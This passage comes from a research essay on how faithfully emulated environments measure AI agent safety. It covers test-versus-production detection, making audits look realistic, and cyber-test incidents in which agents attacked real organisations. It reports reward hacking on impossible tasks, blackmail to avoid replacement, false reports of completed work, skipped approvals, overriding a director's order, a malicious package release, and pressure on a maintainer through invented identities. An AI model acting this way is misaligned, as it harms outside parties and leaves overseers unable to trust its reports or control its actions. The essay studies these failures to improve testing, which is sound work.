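*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) presents a more general version for systems that shut down nuclear reactors. The method divides the demands on such a system into classes and assigns failures to the least-tested class first, up to its full share of real use. An untested class therefore counts as failing every time, which gives the formula above.

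They also show how much the limit can change when the tests include a condition but rarely try it. In their example, one class receives only 6 of 3,000 tests. The limit is 0.1% if that class makes up the same 0.2% of real demands, but rises to 4.0% if it makes up 10.2%. Running another 300 tests of that class alone lowers the 4.0% limit to about 0.2%. An operator whose emulator can take R2's link down should therefore do so in a few hundred runs, even if the link rarely goes down in production.

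Agent test runs can easily fail to be independent. If 3,000 runs consist of ten tickets repeated 300 times each, they provide little evidence about how the agent would handle a ticket outside those ten. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can build doubts about independence into a conservative bound.

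The missing share *m* also has to be a share of tasks. CrystalNet's procedure could have missed about 60% of ByteDance's incidents, but that figure can't be used for *m* because those incidents may have come from a tiny share of the company's changes. An operator could estimate *m* by checking what share of a random sample of past tickets the emulator could not have reproduced.

### Hiding harm and exaggerating it

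A difference can bias a test in either direction. The table sorts differences by what they change, with examples mostly from the R1 ticket.

| What differs | How it can hide harm | How it can exaggerate harm | Usual direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Available actions | The copy lacks the command that would restart the whole router | R2's route can never arrive, so the agent cannot close the ticket safely | Depends on whether a harmful or a safe option is missing |
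| Consequences | With no traffic in the copy, an overloaded R2 drops nothing | A faulty model predicts an outage that real routers would not have | Hides |
| Observations | Monitoring is complete and free of false alarms | Old routes stay on the screen, so the agent starts needless repairs | Hides |
| Permissions and people | No colleague takes R2 down in the middle of the drain | Nobody is there to refuse approval or stop the agent | Depends on the agent's job |
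| Time and load | A small routing table converges in seconds | An overloaded test server makes convergence slower than in production | Hides |
| Scoring | The checker looks only at the final state | The checker counts a broken tool as unsafe conduct | Hides |

The "usual direction" is a judgement about the environments described so far. They tend to be quieter, smaller and faster than production, and their checkers don't detect temporary damage.

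A cyber range without defenders can overstate or understate harm, depending on the agent's job. If the agent plays an attacker, the range probably exaggerates the damage, because security staff in production might notice the first break-in and disconnect the machine. If the agent does maintenance, the range can miss harm that defenders could cause. A security team might mistake a drain for an attack and lock the agent out halfway through, leaving nobody to watch the traffic already moving to R2.

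Tasks with no permitted solution exaggerate how often agents do harm. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding agents tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set of these tasks, while models cheated less on another set. This shows that GPT-5 sometimes cheats, but 54% is a poor estimate of how often it would cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution. The blocked versions in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' benchmark had a similar effect. But some real tickets are impossible too, so a test suite in which every ticket has a permitted solution would miss some of the harm agents do.

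A simulated organisation can produce an unrealistic volume of messages even when each message is plausible. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate the email traffic of real organisations. Individual messages were plausible, but the simulated people gradually stopped starting new conversations, and the traffic dwindled. When the researchers had a tenth of the accounts send real messages on schedule, the traffic continued, but the models wrote too much. An operations agent tested in such an organisation would have to find an important warning in an inbox that was either nearly empty or far too full.

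When automated graders err, they mostly miss harm. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test organised by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from several countries, compared two language-model judges with human annotators. The judges disagreed with the humans in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. The test could also exaggerate harm, because on some harmless tasks an agent failed on safety if it could not get its tools to work. The tools themselves contributed to these failures, since one simulated GitHub search did not support syntax that works on the real site.

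### What each claim can tolerate

A difference that hides harm cannot overturn a finding that a failure can happen, because the tester has already observed one. To rule out the environment as the cause, the tester needs to check only the part that mattered in that run, such as whether R2's route really was missing when the agent shut the session.

By contrast, anything that hides harm can overturn a claim that harm does not occur, even if it is only a condition missing from the copy. Differences that only exaggerate harm do not undermine the claim and can even strengthen it, since an agent that never cheats on impossible tickets is unlikely to cheat on easy ones.

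Emulation errors can raise or lower a measured harm rate, and errors that cancel out for one agent may not cancel out for another. OpenAI's 21-fold error came mostly from the environment.

A comparison between agents can remain accurate despite quite large errors in a benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents (rank correlation 0.958). These scores measured task completion, not safety. An error in the environment is more likely to distort a comparison when it interacts with something that varies between agents, such as how long they think or how often they check their work.

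### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct way to test whether a difference matters is to build two versions of an environment that differ only in that respect. The tester runs the same agent on the same tasks in both, starting each pair of runs from the same state and scoring them by the same rule, and then compares the harm rates.

This works best for fairly common harms. A tester needs about 1,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the tester needs about 23,500 runs of each. For rare harms, a tester could instead count a more frequent warning sign, such as the agent closing the session without checking R2 again.

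#### Time

*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) came close to isolating the effect of time passing while a model thinks. Eight models that can interpret images steered a simulated robot through city streets with moving pedestrians and vehicles. Each model tried the same 36 routes in two versions of the simulation, one that paused while the model was thinking and one that kept running.

The robots reached their destination in 91.3% of paused runs and 94.1% of real-time runs, so measuring only task success would have revealed no problem. But in real time, the share of runs completed without any safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, and collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per run. The models' ranking also changed. Grok went from relatively few collisions to the most. A model called Inkling had the fewest in the paused world, but Anthropic's Fable had the fewest in real time, so anyone using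 the paused runs to choose the safest model would have chosen the wrong one.

About 84% of the real-time collisions happened while the model was thinking. These include pedestrians walking into a waiting robot, so their number depends partly on how well the simulated pedestrians avoid obstacles. Collisions during the robot's actions are better evidence that its decisions were out of date, and these rose from 3.3 to 6.4 per run. The real-time prompt also differed by encouraging shorter moves when the surroundings were changing, so Xu and colleagues don't attribute the changes in behaviour to timing alone.

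They also had the models think longer in the real-time world. Collisions while the robot was acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but collisions while it was thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Only the small improvement could have shown up in a paused world, where nothing can hit the robot while it thinks.

The time an agent spends thinking can make a router change safer or riskier. If the routes keep converging while the agent thinks, a slow agent's thinking time covers part of the necessary wait, and the same agent on faster hardware might shut the session too early. But a slow agent also leaves more time for R2 to fail after the agent has checked it. An emulator that pauses between commands would not reproduce either effect.

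#### Tools and consequences

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) compared the text answers of two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, with their actions. They asked the models to make transfers from a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger ones. The prompts and rules stayed the same, but in one version the models could only answer in text, while in the others they could make transfers.

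Llama never broke the rules when it could only write text. With tools, it broke them in 63% of plain requests, and the rate ranged from 12 to 85% depending on how the request was worded. Mistral followed the rules on plain requests even with tools but broke them in 76% of ambiguous ones. The two conditions measure different things, since a model that can only write text cannot make a forbidden transfer. Still, someone who tested Llama only in text could have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

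The two versions with tools also differed in whether the bank blocked forbidden transfers or let them through. On requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the bank blocked them, and completed one in 41% when it didn't. Yu and colleagues reasonably conclude that counting only completed harm underestimates the risk. But the gap between the two figures isn't simply the share of attempts that a safeguard stops, because the figures come from separate runs and the model can behave differently in each. In their published example, it tried to send $2,000 at once when the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and sent $1,000 twice when it didn't.

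In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues removed either the agents' Python tool or their shell tools, and neither change had a significant effect on success. Python and the shell were both still installed on the test machine, and an agent could often do the same work with the remaining tool. A missing command in an emulator likewise matters most when the agent has no substitute for it.

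#### People

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers in an existing benchmark of airline and shop customer service with real people. The researchers recruited 451 participants to play the customers in 165 tasks, and kept the agent and the scoring rule the same. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, gave all their details at the start and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people, which the researchers call an "easy mode". More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

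*Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds a less uniform bias, with simulated customers making agents look worse on hard tasks but better on moderate ones. Changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Neither study measured harm, so they don't show whether a manager who writes "just get R1 out" and ignores questions makes an agent less careful, though that might well happen.

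#### Resources and pressure

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* varied only the computing resources behind Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-equipped setups, which is often more than the difference between leading models. Terminal-Bench later adjusted each task's time, memory and processing power so that shortages would no longer affect the score. This makes comparisons fairer, but it also removes shortages that an agent may face on a busy production server.

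Other studies have changed the pressure on an agent. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) made travel-planning tasks longer, noisier and more constrained, without attacking the agent, and concludes that such pressure alone can weaken safe behaviour. The added constraints also gave the agents more rules to break, which complicates the comparison. According to *Workerville* (2026), earlier studies had examined factors such as supervisors' demands and pressure from colleagues, but nobody had systematically measured how they combine to affect safety. Changing one feature at a time cannot detect such combined effects. For example, a tight deadline might do great harm when routes take three minutes to converge but none when they take ten seconds.

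#### Experiments nobody has published

For networks, the most useful experiments would give the same agent the same tickets in two environments and compare the harm rates. No published experiment seems to have done this for real router firmware and a generic model, small and full-sized routing tables, copies with and without customer traffic, or ranges with and without defenders. SREGym ran the same problems with and without unrelated disturbances, but it measured whether agents succeeded, not what damage they did. Researchers have tested realism cues and authority cues more directly, in experiments prompted by cases where agents mistook production for a test.

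Comparing routing tables would be fairly easy. A tester could load the R1 ticket into one emulator with a few hundred routes and another with a full internet table, and count how often the agent in each shuts down the session while a destination has no other route. If the rates were close for several agents, the smaller table would probably be good enough for that ticket.

### Crude tests and real failures

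One objection is that crude environments already reveal real failures, so more faithful ones may not be worth building. ToolEmu is good evidence that crude environments reveal real failures, because nearly all the severe failures it retried on a real terminal happened there too. For example, a tester doesn't need an accurately emulated disk to discover that an agent deletes files without asking.

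The paired experiments test the objection better because they show what is lost in the cruder version. In the paused version of Xu and colleagues' streets, about 80% of runs failed to finish safely, which was enough to show that the agents were unsafe. But most of the collisions did not appear in that version, and the model with the fewest collisions there was not the one with the fewest in the unpaused version. Yu and colleagues' text-only version was less accurate still, with no violations by Llama.

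A crude test can find a failure only if it includes the step where the failure occurs. The paused streets still let the robot move and hit things, but the text-only bank left out the transfer itself. For the R1 ticket, a rough emulator would reveal an agent that never waits for convergence, as long as routes take some time to arrive. It would not reveal an agent that always waits two minutes, which is long enough in the emulator but too short in production. Crude tests can therefore reject bad agents with little effort, but passing one is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

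Realism also makes testing riskier. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that a fully realistic test without precautions could cause the harm it was meant to detect. It argues that current environments can become much more realistic before the danger grows significantly, for example if testers choose goals unlikely to lead to serious harm or put agents where harm is difficult to cause. But making harm difficult also hides harmful behavior, unless testers count the attempts that the safeguards stopped.

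## How agents tell a test from production

A giveaway such as a virtual device's model name spoils a propensity test only if the agent notices it and then behaves differently. Researchers have measured models' ability to notice much more thoroughly than how noticing affects their behavior. Nearly all the evidence comes from chatbots and coding agents, but a network operator could apply the same methods to transcripts of maintenance work.

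### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from an evaluation or from real use. Testers often ask several such questions and score the transcript by the share of "evaluation" answers. They usually summarise the scores as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real session.

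Suppose a model scores three tests at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real sessions at 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of one test and one real session, the test has the higher score in all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study. It tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 models. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The two studies used different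 transcripts, so their figures don't show how much recognition improved between them. The newest models in the second study date from March 2026, and current ones may do better.

Whether a model classifies a transcript as a test depends heavily on the question it is given. On one set of programming tasks and one set of business tasks, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the transcripts as meant to measure a model's performance, but at least 89% as coming from a benchmark when the choice was between a benchmark and production. Models also responded differently to the same evidence. One business task required a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and included a note that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as a clear sign of a test, while GPT-5.4 responded that real work gets reviewed too. Needham and colleagues used the same five questions for every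 model. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, which raised the AUROC by up to 0.08.

The model that wrote a transcript also affects how real it looks. Real sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like real use to every judging model. The writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in the scores of real sessions, when it should have explained none. The effect remained after the judging model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. If an operator compares a new agent's test runs with last year's production logs from a different agent, the new agent may be telling the two writers apart rather than telling a test from production.

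Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model about tests may itself make it suspicious. AUROC offers some protection because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, which doesn't change if the question raises them all equally. It doesn't help if the question raises suspicion mostly about ambiguous real sessions. The model could also answer dishonestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. If the model answers honestly, they treat the result as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted.

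### Counting remarks

A tester can avoid the leading question by searching the agent's output and written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and reported the results in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They gave models simulated research work inside an AI company. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. With reasoning off, the figures were 26.5% and 12.7%.

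GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute had no access to its reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't recognise one. Summaries of the reasoning can also omit such remarks. *Value Leakage* (2026) found more evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning than in the summaries that users normally receive. Even the full reasoning gives only a lower bound on evaluation awareness, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

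The reverse error is to assume that any remark about a possible test reflects a settled belief. Souly and colleagues often saw models make such a remark, carry on, and later reason confidently as if the task were real.

Testers normally use another language model to count instances of evaluation awareness, and some models are bad at it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges' ratings of 65 transcripts with a person's. The correlation with the person's ratings was 0.82 for Claude Opus 5 but only 0.25 for GPT-5.4. Judges also missed more when they scored about forty kinds of behaviour at once instead of evaluation awareness alone.

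### Reading activations

The remaining approach ignores what the model writes and examines its activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it processes text. The usual tool is a linear probe. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs in three steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts in which one says that the model is talking to a real user and the other says that it is talking to an AI evaluator.
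2. Record the activations at one layer of the model for both prompts, and average the differences over all the pairs. This average is a direction in the space of activations.
3. For a new prompt, measure how far its activations point along that direction. This is the prompt's score.

Nguyen and colleagues' best probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.517 for a random direction. One of their probes classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four deception-testing collections as tests, depending on the collection.

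Heidari and colleagues then compared a probe's scores with the models' own remarks about being evaluated. In all six open models they examined, a probe at the best layer separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of every model's responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the response would contain one. For most of the models, a random direction predicted this about as well. But when the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations as the model wrote, the models they tried this on talked about evaluation more. The direction is evidently connected to awareness in some way, but testers can't use probe scores and remarks interchangeably.

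Benchmarks tend to be tidier than real conversations, so a probe might also succeed by responding to the tidiness, without the model having any view about its situation. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models to explain why they thought a prompt was a test. Models with under five billion parameters gave formatting or artificial-looking details as the reason more than 90% of the time. For models of around 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, and most of the other reasons concerned the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered. If this trend continues in much larger models, giving emulated routers more natural names will do little to make a test convincing. Outside testers usually can't check this with a probe, because companies don't give them access to the activations of commercial models.

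### Suspicious tasks and suspicious environments

An agent may suspect a test because of its task, such as a ticket that offers a chance to switch off the audit log, or because its surroundings look fake, such as a routing table that never changes. Either is suspicious even if everything else is ordinary. Souly and colleagues call the two effects task-driven and environment-driven awareness, and they found a way to separate them.

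Their tests use Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. One language model, the auditor, receives a short description of a scenario and generates everything that the model under test (the target) sees, including the user's messages and the replies from tools. The institute made the simulations more realistic by copying the tools and prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers also summarised tasks from staff members' real Claude Code work sessions and had the auditor simulate them. Any remaining difference between a real session and its simulation then comes mainly from the environment.

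Given one real and one simulated session, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulated one, and the best, the early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated session gave the target an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models picked it out easily and often cited the high stakes in their reasoning. In this comparison, the real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each simulated session came from the model that was judging, so a difference in writing style could explain some of the 62% accuracy.

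Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven awareness undermines a test less. If production contains the same kinds of task in the same proportions, an agent will be just as suspicious there, and the test still represents production. There is some evidence that models doubt real situations. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 considered real conversations with harmful requests less realistic than ordinary real conversations. The argument doesn't apply to emergencies that no agent has yet faced in production, which are often the subject of safety tests.

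The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested. Evaluation awareness threatens findings of no harm, like this one, more than any other kind. Souly and colleagues accept that their scenarios might have missed a model that would commit sabotage in other circumstances.

A network operator could easily repeat the comparison. It would replay last month's routine drains in the emulator, then show the agent both transcripts of each drain and ask which came from the emulator. If the agent usually answered correctly, it would be detecting something about the emulator, since the tickets were the same. The same agent would need to have done both sets of drains, or its answers might again reflect differences in writing style.

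### Making an audit look real

Kissane and colleagues scored such comparisons by the realism win rate, the share in which the judge mistakes the test for the real session. They gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from. In audits that tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible test, the library raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

The library had little effect in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario to be more plausible, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the library then raised it only to 19.3%.

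Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and let the target's own judgement shape the audit. Whenever the auditor is about to act, for example by writing a tool's reply, their method, called critique refinement, does the following:

1. The auditor drafts the action.
2. A separate copy of the target model reads the draft with the conversation so far, and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
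3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one.
5. The critique and rewriting happen a second time. Four drafts go through this process in parallel, and a knockout contest decides which one the audit uses.

Their other method runs the target inside the actual software that coding agents use in production, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so its system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are genuine. The researchers intercept the traffic between this software and the target to control what the target sees. They call the method DISH, for Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness, where a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

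The tests of critique refinement covered 149 scenarios, and the tests of the harness covered 24 coding scenarios (12 originals and 12 rewordings). The judge was always a copy of the target.

| Target | Win rate without and with critique refinement | Win rate in coding without and with the real harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
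| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Refinement made the audits more realistic, but Claude Opus 4.8 still identified the audit in 93% of comparisons. In a variant of the experiment, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated audits as more realistic than real conversations 66% of the time before any refinement. The win rate therefore depends on which model is judging, and an operator who upgrades its agent would have to measure it again.

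Using the harness and critique refinement together gave the highest win rate in coding for every target, though it was still only 9% for GPT-5.5. With so few scenarios, the harness alone brought a statistically significant improvement only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Critique refinement reduced the number of remarks about being tested, but the harness alone didn't.

Many of the coding scenarios were far more dramatic than ordinary programming, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated the institute's same-task comparison. They took the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor re-create the rest. Even with the best single method, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 identified the re-creation more than 80% of the time. The institute's figure was 62%, but the sessions, simulations and questions all differed, so newer models may account for only part of the increase.

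Refinement takes a lot of computing power, which a tester could use for longer audits instead. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this by giving the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and letting it go back and try other approaches. The worst of the resulting conversations contained more misconduct than the refined audits, but even the most realistic had a win rate of only 18% for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for refinement. A tester who just wants to find failures would therefore do better with longer audits, while one who wants to know how the model behaves in ordinary use has more reason to use refinement.

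### What the realistic audits found

But the audits also drifted away from what they were supposed to test. Dangerous situations are rare in real use, so advice to make a conversation more realistic often amounts to removing the danger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for following the original scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and fell less for the other targets. A few of GPT-5.5's audits never reached the test because routine work used up all the turns.

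The researchers traced GPT-5.5's larger drop to its role as critic. Its critiques referred to the audit's specific aim only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8, and the audits stayed closer to their purpose when Opus 4.8 replaced it as critic. Realism also improved in the audits that had not drifted, so drift doesn't explain the gains. But a tester who refined the R1 ticket this way would have to check that the final version still had the deadline and still lacked the route.

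The refined audits also drew out different misconduct. They were longer, built up more gradually and contained fewer blunt demands. The overall misconduct score rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5.

Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work. In one audit set in a law firm, a partner dismissed its objection, and it then drafted entries on grounds it had called legally unsound in its own memo. Opus 4.8 more often misreported its work. It told a director that a compliance notice had gone to two named people, when it had no email tool and had only written a file. It also sometimes skipped approval steps. The original audits could hardly have revealed this, because they were shorter and had fewer tools and no approval steps. An agent on a long maintenance job would similarly have more opportunities to report checks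 it never ran.

GPT-5.5's lower score can be explained by changes to the scenarios rather than by better behaviour. In one scenario, it monitored emissions at a power station. In the original audit, it found evidence that the plant had understated its emissions and alerted the regulator. It stood down when a director told it to, but after learning that a false filing was an hour away, it overrode the order and sent a second alert. In the refined version, nobody gave such an order, no emissions limit was exceeded and the plant manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel and left the decision to management. The refined audit had removed the crisis, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would respond to the same crisis in a believable setting.

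Language-model judges gave all these misconduct scores, and nobody checked their scores against human judgments. Two judges rated the refined audits on whether Opus 4.8 had ignored its operator's instructions, and one gave 17 audits a high score while the other gave none.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Refining the audits changed their requests, pressure and length as well as their realism, and any of these could have changed the models' behaviour. The changes in misconduct therefore do not prove that models behaved differently because they recognised the cruder audits. A cleaner experiment would hold the situation fixed and vary only what the model believes about it.

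In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic told the model to work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting. The model concluded that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs and an evaluation in 64.8%, and didn't decide in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs that it called real and in 6.5% of those that it called evaluations.

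The gap is very large, but the runs were grouped by whether the model called the scenario real, so that belief may not have caused the difference. Every run had the same prompt, and a line of reasoning that happened to take the threat seriously might have led the model both to call the scenario real and to blackmail. Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. If the belief did cause the difference, the test understated the risk, because the model behaved better when it thought it was being tested.

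*Value Leakage*, which studies how models' own values bias their answers, greatly reduced the bias in one task by adding a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. An explicit announcement can therefore change behaviour, though a suspicion the model forms on its own might have a weaker effect. The paper concludes that the original bias probably didn't come from hidden evaluation awareness, because the announcement should have changed nothing if the models had already been treating the prompt without it as a test.

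Changing a model's activations directly to alter its evaluation awareness gives mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* recounts that when Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) describes one case in which increasing awareness turned a refusal into compliance, and another in which reducing it did the same.

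One reason for the conflict may be that a model can suspect different kinds of test, which a single rate of evaluation awareness would not distinguish. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) inserted a thought at the start of the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model refused fewer harmful requests when the thought described a capability test than when it described a safety test. An agent with the R1 ticket might likewise hurry to finish if it suspects a capability test, but wait for convergence if it suspects a safety test.

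Sceptics can fairly reply that recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it. An AUROC of 0.89 shows only that a model can classify transcripts when asked. Several results support the sceptics. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing remarks about evaluation had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models, but also cites another in which such changes affected the rate of covert actions. When Kissane and colleagues made their audits much more realistic, Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before.

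The sceptics are right that a high AUROC doesn't invalidate a safety test, but the null results don't establish that recognition is harmless in general, since it did have an effect in other models and tasks, sometimes a large one. Kissane and colleagues themselves caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain about its situation, and their improved audits were still less realistic than real sessions. For now, operators have to measure the effect of recognition for their own agents and the kind of work those agents do.

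### When tests are rare

AUROC compares tests with real sessions in equal terms, whatever their share of the agent's work. In production, tests are rare, and this changes what a suspicion is worth. Suppose an agent flags 90% of tests and wrongly flags 5% of real sessions, and 1% of its sessions are tests. In 10,000 sessions:

- 100 are tests, and the agent flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are real, and the agent flags 495 of them.

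The agent is right about 90 of the 585 sessions it labels as tests, or about 15%. If half of its sessions were tests, as in many experiments, about 95% of those labels would be right with the same ability. Mistaking 5% of real sessions for tests is a realistic error rate for chat, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 labelled about that share of real conversations as evaluations.

The calculation matters most for an agent that is less careful when it suspects a test. For every 90 tests in which it took more risks, it would also take more risks in 495 sessions with real users. These errors may also be more common in unusual sessions. Sonnet 4.5 was more suspicious of real conversations when they were harmful or strange, and a major outage is strange for an agent that mostly does routine maintenance. Such an agent might be most inclined to doubt that the network is real during an outage.

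## When agents mistake production for a test

Between January and July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations' systems, and mostly described those systems as part of the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic published a longer assessment in September that added a fourth.

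All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company, in which an agent must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed gave them access. The prompts did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. The models also ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, which is standard in tests of what a model can do.

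| Model | What led it to real systems | What it did there | What it took them for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Entered the company's application, copied user data and deleted records | A real company taking part in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan relied on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | A simulated internet |
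| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Attacked neighbouring systems and entered one, then stopped when it recognised a real company | A sealed replica of the internet |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outside organisation's machine and collected credentials | Machines set up for the exercise |

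These runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Except in the Mythos 5 case, the model turned to real systems after its assigned target had disappeared or yielded nothing.

### A test with deliberate internet access

A few days after Anthropic's first disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a challenge on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

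Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that the institute counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent, and 21% is only a rough guide to how often Mythos 5 would act out of scope from a clean start.

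In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it still treated the real developers there as part of the exercise.

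### Signs the models misread

Early in its PyPI run, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet and wrote that publishing the package there would not be acceptable. It then convinced itself that the environment was simulated. According to Anthropic, the model did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, and wrongly concluded that the certificates were fake. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training data ends before its release, so the true date can look to it like the future. When security scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

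The other models made similar mistakes. The early Opus 4.6 noticed that the machines around it had all started at the same time and inferred that somebody had just deployed them for the exercise. The internal research model thought one reply had come too quickly to have crossed the real internet.

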